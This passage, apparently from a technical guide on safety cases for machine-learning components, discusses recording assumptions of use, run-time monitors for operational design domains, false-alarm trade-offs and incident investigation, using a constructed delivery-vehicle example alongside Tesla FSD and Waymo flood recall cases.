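| Claims that depend on it | A computed distance of 45 m is really at least 42.6 m | The vehicle stops within 42.6 m from 13 m/s on wet level roads and 12 m/s on wet slopes | The vehicle obeys the speed limit |
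| Evidence | Measurements of every vehicle, empty and fully loaded | 60 stops on wet streets, the weakest at 3.3 m/s² | Survey of every sign on the approved streets |
| How someone checks it | A mechanic measures it after every refit or collision, and once a week | Wheel slip gives an estimate at each stop; a driver repeats the brake test after every tyre change | The software looks up the unit for each street on the map before a round |
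| Owner | Maintenance manager | Lead braking engineer | Head of route-planning software |
| If it is false | The vehicle stays in the depot until a mechanic corrects the height | The dispatcher closes the street, and vehicles leave it at 5 m/s or less | The vehicle uses the limit stored in the map, or doesn't enter the street |
| When to review it | New bracket, tyres or suspension; otherwise yearly | New street, road surface or tyres; every autumn, before the leaves fall | New city or country; new map supplier |

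Filling in the camera record reveals the formula's unstated assumption that the camera stays at its measured height. A full load of parcels presses the suspension down, so the camera may sit lower than it did when a mechanic measured it in the empty vehicle.

It also helps to record the camera height at which the error could cause harm. If the software assumes a height of 1.5 m, but the camera is at 1.42 m and the road ahead is 5 cm higher than the map shows, a computed distance of 45 m is really 45 × (1.42 − 0.05) / 1.5, or 41.1 m. That is just short of the 41.2 m the vehicle needs to stop from 13 m/s on a wet level road. A mechanic who finds the camera at 1.46 m should correct it before the next round, and should also ask how long it has been there if it is at 1.42 m.

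The friction record reports 60 independent stops with no result below 3 m/s², which is still compatible with almost 5% of stops being below it. A reader can work this out because the record gives the number of stops instead of saying only "verified by testing". The stops are also evidence only for the streets and weather in which they were made.

The row of dependent claims shows which claims to recheck when an assumption changes. Suppose brake tests on the port's wet cobbles measure a deceleration of 2 m/s². The operator can use the record to find the two speed limits that are no longer safe there, without rechecking the claims about detection.

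A wrong assumption about sign units can be dangerous even though the vehicle's top speed is 15 m/s (54 km/h). That limit prevents the vehicle from reaching 97 km/h after misreading a "60", but it doesn't prevent errors at lower speeds. If a "30" sign outside a school is in km/h and the software reads it as mph, the vehicle travels at 48 km/h, and its stopping distance on a dry road is 31 m instead of 15 m. It could then not stop in time for a child who steps out 20 m ahead, although it could have at 30 km/h. Having the software pass a unit along with every number would remove the assumption, which would be better than monitoring it.

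### Vague entries

Suppose the developer had written "the vehicle is for use in suitable weather". The dispatcher might think drizzle is suitable, and after an accident the developer could say it obviously wasn't. No measurement could show that the entry was false, so nobody could be responsible for checking it.

A testable assumption about rain is "rain stays below 2.5 mm per hour on the vehicle's own sensor, averaged over one minute; above that, the vehicle stops accepting deliveries". Two people who look at the same sensor log will agree on whether the rain stayed below that limit. A practical test for any entry is to ask what reading would prove it false and who would see that reading.

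An entry can pass this test and still cover the wrong condition. The rain sensor reads zero half an hour after a storm, while the street is still wet, so the entry on rain can't replace the one on friction.

### How records fail

Some of the most dangerous assumptions go unrecorded because nobody notices making them. The Ariane developers knew about the horizontal bias variable, but according to Lions, the reviewers never realised what could result from letting the alignment function run during flight.

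Some unnoticed assumptions are easy to find, because every constant in the software that uses a model's output is an assumption. In the delivery vehicle, these constants are 1.5 for camera height, 1,000 for focal length and 5 for braking. An engineer can search the code for such numbers in a day and ask where each came from. This search won't find assumptions that were never written as numbers, such as the belief that people at the kerb wait for a gap in the traffic. Paterson and colleagues want safety engineers and machine-learning developers to work out the context together, to avoid assumptions that would invalidate the safety case.

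Other assumptions disappear at a handover. The Ariane supplier had only the specification to work from. In the constructed example, information passes from the seller of the photographs to the model's developer, then to the vehicle's manufacturer, the operator and the garage. If each passes on a shorter summary than it received, the mechanic who fits a new bracket receives none of the assumptions. A label on the bracket reading "1.50 m, tell maintenance before moving" would help more than another page in the safety case.

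Recording every assumption can also obscure the important ones, as it did in the Ariane project's documents. An operator given 2,000 unranked assumptions will check very few of them properly. It is better to rank them by how small an error in each would break a safety claim, and to spend most of the effort on the most sensitive ones.

Organisations also write limits mainly to shift blame to someone else. For example, the vehicle's manual might say "Do not use on slippery roads", even though the operator can't measure grip in advance. Such a limit doesn't reduce the hazard, but the manufacturer can cite it in court.

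Using a system outside its stated purpose can also shift legal duties. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* describes a lawyer's hypothetical in which Microsoft forbids customers to use its Copilot assistant to filter job applications, but someone in a company does so anyway. The company might then become the provider of a high-risk system without realising it. A court may see it differently, but the written ban would not have prevented this use.

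An accurate limit on use is worth stating even if nothing enforces it, because a buyer can read it and choose another product. But a safety case shouldn't count the statement as protection. The manufacturer can enforce many such limits by fitting a sensor or preventing the product from starting. Where it can't, its safety analysis should assume that people will sometimes ignore the limit.

### A checklist for an assessor

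1. Pick five constants from the software that uses the model's output. Ask for the record behind each one.
2. Choose several records and ask the owners for the most recent check. An owner who has left the company, or who has no power to stop the system, doesn't count.
3. Suppose that one assumption is false and work out in numbers what the system would do. Compare the result with the entry for what happens if it is false.
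4. Put the supplier's list beside the integrator's. Ask about anything that appears on only one of them.
5. Find every context and assumption node in the safety argument that has no evidence beneath it. Ask whether a test could provide some.
6. Trace each requirement on the model back to the speeds, distances and delays that produced it, and check that these still apply.
7. Compare the limits in the instructions with the sales material and with what users actually do.
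8. For each limit, ask how the person who must obey it would know that the system had crossed it, and what that person could do in the time available.
9. List every change of place, equipment, supplier and software since the last review. Check that somebody reviewed the records each change affects.
10. Show the list to a driver, mechanic or nurse who works where the system will be used, and ask what is missing.

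## Detecting at run time that conditions have left the domain

The operator of the delivery vehicle has decided to keep it out of fog at the port, but fog can arrive halfway through a round. The vehicle therefore needs a run-time monitor, a function that checks for problems while the system is working and triggers a fallback when it finds one. Several different functions are called run-time monitors, and some do not help with the hazard on the wet slope.

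### Three monitors

An ODD monitor compares measured conditions, such as rainfall, gradient and speed, with the declared limits. An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor compares the model's input with the training data. A safety-limit monitor compares the model's output, or the resulting command, with limits from the safety analysis, such as a top speed or how fast a pedestrian can move.

In each situation below, only one of the three raises an alarm.

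| Situation (constructed example) | ODD monitor | OOD monitor | Safety-limit monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle travels at 15 m/s on a wet street, and the detector correctly marks a pedestrian | Alarm: the limit on wet roads is 13 m/s | Nothing: the training pictures include rain | Nothing: the detection is plausible and the speed is within the overall cap |
| Sunlight reflected from a glass building whites out the picture, and the detector marks nobody | Nothing: the light level and the angle of the sun are within limits | Alarm: the picture is far brighter than the training pictures | Nothing: an empty street breaks no limit |
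| In an ordinary picture, a pedestrian's estimated distance jumps from 40 m to 12 m within 0.1 s | Nothing | Nothing | Alarm: nobody moves at 280 m/s |

A safety-limit monitor could flag the wet street if it recalculated the stopping distance for a wet road, but it would then need the same road measurement that the ODD monitor needs.

A monitor that checks only the model cannot catch a correct detection being used outside the operational design domain. Even a perfect error detector, which rejects every wrong output and accepts every right one, would accept the detection, and a high confidence score would be justified. Better error detectors are useful for other reasons, but they do not help prevent the resulting accident.

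### A comparison on runway images

In a recent experiment, Dario and colleagues tested an ODD monitor, an OOD monitor and an "out-of-model-scope" (OMS) monitor on the same task. An OMS monitor checks the model's internal values or outputs for signs that this particular model is making a mistake. Some OMS methods resemble a safety-limit monitor, for example by checking the size of a detected object or whether it suddenly disappears. But an OMS monitor is meant to predict whether the output is wrong, while a safety-limit monitor checks whether acting on the output would break a safety rule. The experiment didn't include a safety-limit monitor.

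The task was to mark the runway in pictures taken during landing. The researchers started with 12,212 synthetic training pictures made with Google Earth Studio, and found that only about 64% of them were inside the ODD they had declared. They discarded the rest and trained a small object detector, YOLOv5-n. Then they arranged the monitors in series:

1. The ODD monitor checks six numbers that describe the aircraft's position and attitude. For instance, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, with a roll of at most 10° either way. The ODD also requires clear daylight, but the monitor doesn't check this because the synthetic pictures come without weather data.
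2. The OOD monitor measures four properties of the picture: brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. It rejects any picture in which one of these is extreme by the standards of the training pictures.
3. The detector runs on the pictures that remain.
4. The OMS monitor compares values from the detector's last internal layer with the ranges recorded for correct detections in training. It rejects detections that fall outside those ranges.

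The test set had 2,212 synthetic pictures of 79 other runways. Dario and colleagues counted the detector as wrong on a picture if it missed the runway, marked something else, or drew a box that overlapped too little with the true one. The first three numeric columns are shares of all the pictures, and the last is calculated from them by division.

| Monitors | Wrong and rejected | Right but rejected | Wrong but accepted | Error rate among accepted pictures |
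|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.9% | 15.6% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 15.0% | 16.1% | 19.9% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 6.6% | 16.2% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 10.5% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors cut the errors that got through by almost half. Dario and colleagues point out that this reduction is nearly the sum of the reductions from each monitor alone, which they take as evidence that the monitors complement each other.

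The last column is much less encouraging. The three monitors together rejected 40.8% of the pictures and caught 9.7 percentage points of the errors. Rejecting the same share at random would have caught 8.2, so most of the improvement came from using the detector less. Three independent monitors that rejected pictures at random would also have a combined gain close to the sum of their separate gains. Only the OMS monitor did clearly better than chance by itself, catching about twice as many errors as random rejection at the same rate.

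In a second experiment, the researchers degraded the test pictures with blur, noise, artificial fog and excess brightness, at three levels of severity. They left the position data unchanged, so the ODD monitor had nothing to detect. In the heaviest fog, the detector was wrong on 29.3% of the pictures. The OOD monitor missed errors on only 1.2% of the pictures, but it rejected nearly 95% of them, including most of those the detector had got right. It was weaker on medium "frosted" blur, where the detector was wrong on 38.6% of the pictures and the monitor caught errors on 6% of them. The monitor's four simple measurements of each picture evidently don't cover every kind of degradation.

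Dario and colleagues consider the high rejection rate acceptable because such pictures are rare in practice. That is reasonable for an aircraft that rarely flies in fog. At a port with foggy mornings, the same monitor would effectively ban driving in fog. That may be the right policy, but the operator should choose it knowingly. Dario and colleagues conclude that the availability of systems with these monitors is still too low for safety-critical use.

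Their scoring also penalizes a monitor for rejecting any picture on which the detector was right, which is a limitation when hazards can arise without a model error. Under this scoring, an alarm from the delivery vehicle's ODD monitor on the wet slope would count as false, and switching the monitor off would improve its availability score. Assessing an ODD monitor requires comparing its alarms with the actual conditions, or with whether the system could have acted safely on the output.

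### Building a monitor for fog

Suppose the delivery vehicle's ODD at the port requires visibility of at least 200 m. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) If possible, the monitor should use a different sensor from the pedestrian detector's camera, because fog that spoils the camera's pictures can also spoil a fog estimate made from them. The operator therefore fits a separate sensor that measures how much light the air scatters.

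Putting the alarm threshold at 200 m would be a mistake, for two reasons. The sensor can read up to 25% too high, so a reading of 250 m may mean a true visibility of 200 m. The vehicle also needs time. The sensor takes 10 seconds to respond, and slowing gently from 13 m/s to 9 m/s takes another 4. If visibility can fall by 10 m every second as the vehicle drives into a fog bank, it can fall by 140 m in that time. The vehicle should be down to 9 m/s before visibility reaches 200 m, so the threshold is

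(limit + rate of change × delay) × sensor error = (200 + 10 × 14) × 1.25 = 425 m.

The vehicle will therefore slow down on many mornings when visibility is 300 or 400 m, even though it is still inside its ODD. A sensor that responded in 2 seconds would lower the threshold to 325 m, which may help the operator more than a smaller sensor error would. The monitor also needs a higher threshold for returning to normal, perhaps 500 m for five minutes. Otherwise the vehicle would repeatedly speed up and slow down in patchy fog.

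Designers often leave the fallback until last. It has to work in the conditions that triggered it, so it helps to write down what each of its steps depends on.

| Trigger (constructed example) | Fallback | What the fallback depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility reading below 425 m | Slow to 9 m/s and head for the nearest parking bay | The detector finds people at 25 m in fog |
| Visibility reading below 250 m, or no reading for 2 s | Stop in the bay, or at the kerb if no bay is close | Free space, and warning lights that other drivers can see |
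| Dispatcher doesn't respond within 10 s of a stop | Stay parked | The parking brake |

The operator has not yet tested the claim in the first row. If the tests fail, the vehicle has to slow down more or start slowing earlier. Stopping isn't always safe, because a small dark vehicle standing in a foggy lane is a hazard to everyone behind it. Handing control to the dispatcher would be a poor fallback, since the dispatcher would be looking at the same foggy pictures.

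### The helicopter estimator's validity flag

The helicopter weight estimator has about the simplest ODD monitor possible. Valot and colleagues require the component to output a flag with each weight, "validity=True" if the inputs are inside the ODD and "validity=False" otherwise. Fixed rules about the 14 flight parameters determine the flag. The developers may have tightened the parameters' limits where data were thin or the model did poorly. An engineer can read every rule and test it with values just inside and just outside each limit.

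The flag matters because the estimated weight alone would rarely seem wrong. The model's last step clamps its output to the range between the helicopter's empty weight and its maximum take-off weight, so a safety-limit monitor that looked for impossible weights would never raise an alarm. If someone overloaded the helicopter by 300 kg, the estimator could report at most the maximum take-off weight, which is a plausible value.

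The flag might not turn false in that case, because an overloaded take-off could keep all 14 flight parameters within their limits. "True" means only that the inputs obey the rules. In the planned system, a separate out-of-distribution (OOD) model is meant to detect unfamiliar combinations of permitted values.

The system that receives the weight, not the component, chooses the fallback. It has to read the flag and, when the flag is false, switch to a sensible alternative, such as the pessimistic sum of crew, fuel and payload that operators use now. If a programmer connects the weight to a display and forgets the flag, the monitor gives no protection even when it works correctly. An integration test should feed the component an input outside the ODD and check what appears on the pilot's screen.

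### How many alarms are real

A monitor can have a low rate of false alarms and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose conditions are outside the delivery vehicle's domain 1% of the time. The monitor catches 95% of those moments and raises a false alarm in 2% of the rest. In 10,000 moments, this gives:

| | Outside the domain | Inside the domain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 198 | 293 |
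| No alarm | 5 | 9,702 | 9,707 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 293 alarms, or 32%, are real. The monitor also misses 5 of the 100 moments outside the domain, one in twenty. In general, if p is the share of time outside the domain, s the share of those moments that the monitor catches and f its false-alarm rate,

share of alarms that are real = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

The result depends heavily on p, which varies from place to place. In a town where conditions are outside the domain 0.1% of the time, fewer than 5% of the same monitor's alarms would be real, compared with about 84% in a town where conditions are outside it 10% of the time. Moving a vehicle can therefore make its monitor's alarms much less or more trustworthy, even though the monitor hasn't changed.

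One remedy is to require two alarms in a row. If the errors in successive readings are independent, the false-alarm rate falls from 2% to 0.04%, and about 96% of the confirmed alarms are real. The chance of catching a departure with the first two readings falls to about 90%, and every confirmed alarm comes one reading later. But the errors are seldom independent; a spider web across the visibility sensor, for example, will make the second reading as wrong as the first.

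### The cost of unnecessary stops

With 500 checks a day and the original figures, the vehicle would have about ten false alarms and five real ones. If it stopped at each alarm and the dispatcher took three minutes to clear it, the false alarms would keep each vehicle stopped for half an hour a day, or ten hours in total across a fleet of twenty.

False alarms can also reduce safety. A van may run into the back of a vehicle that stops for no visible reason. The dispatcher will also learn that two in three alarms are false, and may start clearing them without looking. The monitor would still detect 95% of departures from the domain, but its alarms would no longer prevent vehicles from operating outside it.

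An alarm can justify a fallback even when it is probably false. If continuing outside the domain does M units of expected harm and an unnecessary fallback does C units, a fallback is worthwhile when the probability of being outside the domain is above C / (C + M). If continuing is 50 times as harmful as an unnecessary stop, that threshold is 1/51, or about 2%, so an alarm with a 32% chance of being real easily justifies stopping.

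The factor of 50 is a judgement about how to weigh injured pedestrians against late parcels, and the operator should write it down so that others can dispute it. A less disruptive fallback makes C smaller, which is a good reason to begin by slowing down. Slowing to 9 m/s for twenty seconds causes very little disruption even if the alarm is false, and it gives the sensor time to take another reading.

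### Tesla's degradation detection

The best-documented dispute about a run-time monitor on the road concerns Tesla's optional Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system. It steers, brakes and accelerates, but a driver must supervise it at all times. It observes the road only with cameras. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added a "degradation detection system", meant to recognise when conditions have impaired the cameras and to warn the driver.

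The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation of an estimated 2.4 million vehicles on 17 October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which cars with Full Self-Driving (FSD) engaged entered areas where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One car struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash involved a reported injury.

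On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA had yet to analyse six more recent incidents. The alleged defect is that the degradation detection system fails to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. NHTSA says that, in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

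These allegations mostly concern wrong outputs, unlike the correct detection on the wet slope. The case is relevant here because it depends on whether a system can detect, early enough for the fallback to work, that it has left the conditions it can handle. For FSD the fallback is the driver. In a hypothetical example, a driver at 29 m/s (65 mph) takes 2 seconds to respond and then brakes at 7 m/s². The car needs 58 + 60 = 118 m to stop, which it would cover in about 4 seconds at its original speed. An accurate alert 1 second before the car reached a stationary obstacle would come too late for the driver to brake.

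Tesla started work on an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to NHTSA, Tesla's own analysis made only the weak claim that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes had it been installed. NHTSA's closing notice of the same title (2026) also records Tesla's public claim that it has developed "direct photon-counting" that eliminates the degradation from glare. At the time, NHTSA didn't know when Tesla had deployed the detection update or which cars had it.

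The regulator sent Tesla a long list of questions on 2 July 2026. Several of those in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) are what anyone assessing a monitor should ask:

- how long the system takes to recognise a condition once it comes into view, and how long it then takes to alert the driver;
- which conditions make it disengage, and which it cannot recognise at all;
- its decision threshold, and its counts of correct alarms, false alarms, missed conditions and correct silences;
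- what Tesla changed to reduce false detections and the unnecessary braking they cause, and whether the changes led to more missed conditions.

The last item asks about the trade-off described on the previous pages. NHTSA also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and it requests any studies behind the decision. A manufacturer might have good reasons for a quieter alert, for example that drivers ignore one that sounds too often.

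FOX 29's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* reports, citing Reuters, that Tesla generally says drivers must pay attention and intervene when necessary. This is partly right, because drivers can see fog through the windscreen. But they can't see how glare affects a camera, and may reasonably assume from the lack of a warning that the cameras are working properly. NHTSA says the circumstances of the nine crashes indicate that drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. It also asks Tesla whether a list of public statements is accurate, including a post by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, saying that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Tesla states in a footnote on its website that FSD requires active supervision.

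Tesla also cites favourable overall crash rates. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) gives its figures as 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with FSD engaged, against about 2.1 million for Teslas driven manually with active safety features on. These rates combine all conditions, so they could hide a much higher rate in glare or dust, just as the port's average hid the effect of fog. The crash count doesn't establish the rate in those conditions either, because nobody has published how many miles the cars drove in them, and NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

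Tesla's answers were due by 12 August 2026. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still described the investigation in the present tense, so whether there is a defect is still unresolved. The same article covers a crash that month in which a Tesla hit a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators had not confirmed that the system was active, and nobody has established that poor visibility played a part. If his account is right, even a perfectly timed visibility alert would have helped only if it woke him. A design that uses a person as the fallback therefore also needs to monitor that person.

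### Conditions that no monitor can observe

Some conditions leave no signal that a vehicle can measure in time. For the delivery vehicle, these include the friction of the road ahead and whether the people on the kerb expect traffic to stop for them. A monitor also can't check an attribute that nobody listed, such as wet leaves.

People can observe other conditions that the vehicle cannot. The dispatcher can look up street markets before the round begins, and a mechanic can measure the height of the camera. So for each attribute in the ODD, the operator should decide whether the vehicle checks it continuously, a person checks it beforehand, or neither is possible. If neither is possible, the operator has to assume a bad value and set the speed accordingly, as the specimen ODD does by treating every wet road as slippery. This slows the vehicle on every wet day, including many when the road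 has plenty of grip.

### A learned monitor has a domain of its own

Engineers can write an ODD monitor as a set of rules, which Dario and colleagues regard as an advantage because rules can be verified and certified. They are less optimistic about using rules to check a vision model, since often the only straightforward option is another neural network. But a neural network that detects fog has its own training data, validated conditions and inputs on which it fails, so it seems to need a monitor too, and so on without end.

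The runway experiment provides some evidence for this objection. In the noisiest pictures, the detector was wrong 81.6% of the time, and the OMS monitor caught only about one in 17 of those errors. The monitor uses the detector's internal values, so noise that disrupts the detector can also disrupt the monitor. Shared failures can make undetected errors much more common. Suppose a detector fails in 10% of foggy encounters and a fog monitor misses the fog in 5% of them. Both fail in 0.5% of encounters if the failures are independent, but in 5% if the detector fails whenever the monitor does.

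But the regress can stop, because a monitor may have a much easier job than the model. The fog monitor turns one reading into one decision and doesn't have to find pedestrians. An engineer can test it in a fog chamber at visibilities from 50 m to 1,000 m, then again with ice or dirt on the sensor. The four-property OOD monitor is nearly as easy to inspect, although its limits come from training pictures and can be wrong wherever those are unrepresentative. A neural network that judges whether a scene is "normal" is much harder to test, so it should get less credit in the safety case.

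NHTSA similarly asks Tesla for the size of the training, validation and test sets for two parts of its detection system, and for the number of examples of fog, glare and airborne dust in each set. Those counts matter as much as the score, because a perfect score on a few examples of dust would be evidence as weak as the delivery vehicle's four dim pictures.

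## Investigating an incident and changing the domain

Some departures from the domain get past every monitor, and some accidents happen inside it. After either, someone has to decide whether to change the model, the software that uses its output, the monitor or the ODD. Six questions help, in this order:

1. What did the component output? The answer should come from the log, because the vehicle's behaviour also depends on everything that comes after the model.
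2. Was the output true?
3. Were the actual conditions inside the ODD?
4. Had anyone validated the system in those conditions?
5. Which assumption of use failed?
6. Did a monitor detect the condition, and did the fallback start early enough to work?

In the constructed example of the accident on the wet slope, the detection was correct. The ODD included rain, but nobody had tested the brakes in rain. The assumed deceleration was wrong, and the vehicle had no monitor for wet roads.

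Starting with the output discourages people from retraining the detector before they know whether it was wrong. Answering the third question requires the version of the ODD that was in force at the time of the accident. If the operator excludes wet slopes on the evening of the accident, an investigator who opens the current ODD a month later will see that the accident falls outside it, and may record an ODD exit that never happened.

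### Why the two findings need different remedies

If the condition was inside the ODD but nobody had adequately validated the system for it, the vehicle was where the operator had said it could be. The operator can test the system in that condition and fix whatever fails, or narrow the ODD to exclude it. The operator should also look for other untested conditions in the ODD, because a process that included rain without a brake test has probably made similar mistakes.

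Suppose the delivery vehicle hits someone at 9 p.m., four hours after its ODD requires it to be off the road. The operator has to find out why the vehicle was still out. Perhaps its clock was wrong, or the dispatcher overrode a warning so the vehicle could finish a late round. Depending on the cause, the operator should fix the monitor or the fallback, or reduce the dispatcher's workload. Narrowing the ODD would not help, since it already excludes night, and night tests would be useful only if the operator wanted to start driving at night.

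An accident can also happen in a well-tested condition inside the ODD. Either the tests were unrepresentative, or the accident is one of the few expected at the accepted failure rate. The operator can compare the number of such accidents with the number it expected.

### The Waymo flood recall

On 20 April 2026, flood water in San Antonio, Texas, swept an empty Waymo robotaxi into a creek. The car had entered a flooded road in what Waymo called "a period of intense rain", according to KSAT's *Waymo temporarily pauses San Antonio operations after vehicle entered flooded road* (2026). The airport recorded 4.42 inches (112 mm) of rain that day.

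Waymo gives its own account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the form manufacturers use to report safety defects to the regulator. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles with the company's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. In the filing, Waymo answers some of the six questions.

| Question | Answer in the filing |
|---|---|
| What was the output? | A detection of potentially untraversable flood water |
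| Was it true? | Yes; Waymo describes the flooded section as untraversable |
| Was the condition inside the ODD? | Not stated |
| Was it validated? | Not stated |
| Which assumption failed? | The field for the cause is blank; the defect is that the vehicle "may slow but not stop" |
| Did a monitor detect it? | The vehicle detected the water and carried on at reduced speed; nothing about weather alerts |

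Waymo doesn't say which parts of the software are machine-learned. But few public cases match the wet slope case so closely, with a correct detection followed by an inadequate response.

The third question is the hardest. On the day of the event, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to narrow its "approved scope of operation", roughly the ODD as the company enforces it. The change excluded "additional operating conditions" with an elevated risk of flooding on faster roads. The filing does not place the event outside the scope approved at the time. The word "additional" suggests that the car was inside that scope, because Waymo would otherwise have had less reason to exclude more conditions.

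However, Waymo had already paused its San Francisco service in December 2025 because of a flash flood warning, as KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* reported. So the company may have meant to keep its cars away from floods, and the controls in San Antonio may have failed. Only the scope document in force on 20 April could settle what the company intended.

### The response rule or the ODD

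The defect description suggests that the response rule was at fault. The car detected that the water might be impassable and slowed down, but this was not enough. Whether a better rule would have saved the car depends on how far away it was when it detected the water, and the filing doesn't include that distance.

The speed limit on the road was 40 mph, or 17.9 m/s. A car at that speed that takes 1 second to respond and brakes at 3 m/s² on the wet surface needs about 71 m to stop. If the car detected the water at 100 m, a rule to stop would have kept it out of the flood, and the response rule was at fault. If it detected the water at 40 m, it would still have entered the flood at 13.7 m/s even with a rule to stop. In that case the fault would also lie with an ODD that allowed the car to travel at 40 mph in rain too heavy for it to detect a flood in time.

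A designer could have had a reason for a rule that slows the car without stopping it. If, for example, an unnecessary stop does 1 unit of harm and driving into impassable water does 20, the rule for acting on a monitor's alarm has the car stop when the probability of impassable water is above about 5%. On a faster road, where a stationary car is more likely to be hit from behind, an unnecessary stop might do 4 units of harm, which raises the threshold to 17%. A car that estimated the probability at 10% would then stop on a slow street and continue on a fast one. This would be consistent with Waymo limiting the defect to "higher speed roadways", though nothing in the filing confirms this explanation.

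The car's response rule and its ODD probably both need fixing. A sound rule to stop could have kept the car out of the water, and so could an ODD that excluded the road in such rain. Fixing the response rule is more important, because it would also protect a car that met a flood nobody had predicted.

The same six questions should have been asked about an earlier event. *Waymo set to return to San Antonio after flood incidents paused service* (Texas Public Radio, 2026) reports that another empty Waymo car was stranded in flood water in San Antonio about two weeks before. The recall chronology starts on 20 April and omits this event. It may have happened on a slower road, which the recall doesn't cover, but it was still a warning that the cars could drive into water.

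### How well the narrowing held

A month after Waymo excluded conditions with an elevated risk of flooding, another of its empty cars became stuck when a sudden storm flooded parts of Atlanta on 20 May. The company said this happened before the National Weather Service had issued any flood warning, watch or advisory, and before Waymo's internal triggers could take effect, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*. Waymo could enforce the exclusion only after it received a signal that the risk was elevated.

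A journalist was riding in a second car that afternoon. Her account, in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026), describes three separate problems:

- The car tried to pull over for safety and got stuck in a flooded church car park. Its fallback depended on a dry place to stop.
- It later drove into a flooded road at normal speed. If she judged the speed correctly, this was a different failure from the one in the recall, because the car didn't even slow down. It may have missed the water or misjudged its depth.
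- Under a bridge, it chose the lane with more water while other cars were getting through in the lane beside it.

One passenger's account is limited evidence, but it suggests that the recall described only part of the problem. The newspaper also asked how a car would respond to a flood not caused by weather, such as one from a burst water main, but Waymo didn't answer. A control that depends on weather can't help with that kind of flood.

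By 21 May, Waymo had extended its service pause from San Antonio to Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. The Texas pauses were a precaution against forecast storms, as the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas* (2026) reported, while the Atlanta pause followed the flood. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) also listed Nashville. Service in Atlanta resumed after about a week, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported.

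Passenger service took longer to resume in San Antonio. *Waymo issues software recall for all its vehicles* (Pope and Salazar, 2026) reported that Waymo's cars were driving there again by 13 May, but without passengers. Passengers returned in September, after Waymo had adjusted its weather alerts and updated the software to detect flood water better and change course, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that the service opened to everyone in the city on 14 October, but it contains no test results for floods.

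The next serious test came in San Francisco on 18 November, when 58.7 mm of rain fell on the city centre, the most for that date since 1918. Waymo had followed the storm for hours and reduced its fleet, which lowers the number of cars that meet a flood but does not protect those still on the road. At least five cars stopped in flooded streets, according to the mayor's count in Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco* (2026). Waymo suspended the service at around 11 a.m., according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*, and restored it the next day.

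Unlike in San Antonio, the cars in San Francisco did stop, but some stopped in flooded intersections. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes other drivers having to go around them. One passenger's car stood in the water for half an hour before remote staff moved it. A rule to stop for water also has to make the car stop before it reaches the water and out of other people's way.

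Five days later, Waymo suspended its Bay Area service at 4 a.m., ahead of the next storm. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) quotes the company's statement that "Operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads." The suspension was better timed, but it was also an admission that the September software could not yet drive safely enough in heavy storms.

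On 11 May, NHTSA recorded in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) that Waymo had not supplied the remedy for its recall, and told the company to describe it in an amended report. Waymo has since changed its software, but neither the company nor the regulator appears to have announced a final remedy by 23 November.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo also narrowed its domain after trouble with roadworks, but its restriction was much easier to enforce. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times in April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put operational mitigations in place. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again, this time until it could find the root causes.

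In the filing, Waymo says the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. An investigator should determine which of these failures occurred in each event. If a car recognised the zone and entered it anyway, the problem is in how it responded, and better recognition wouldn't fix that.

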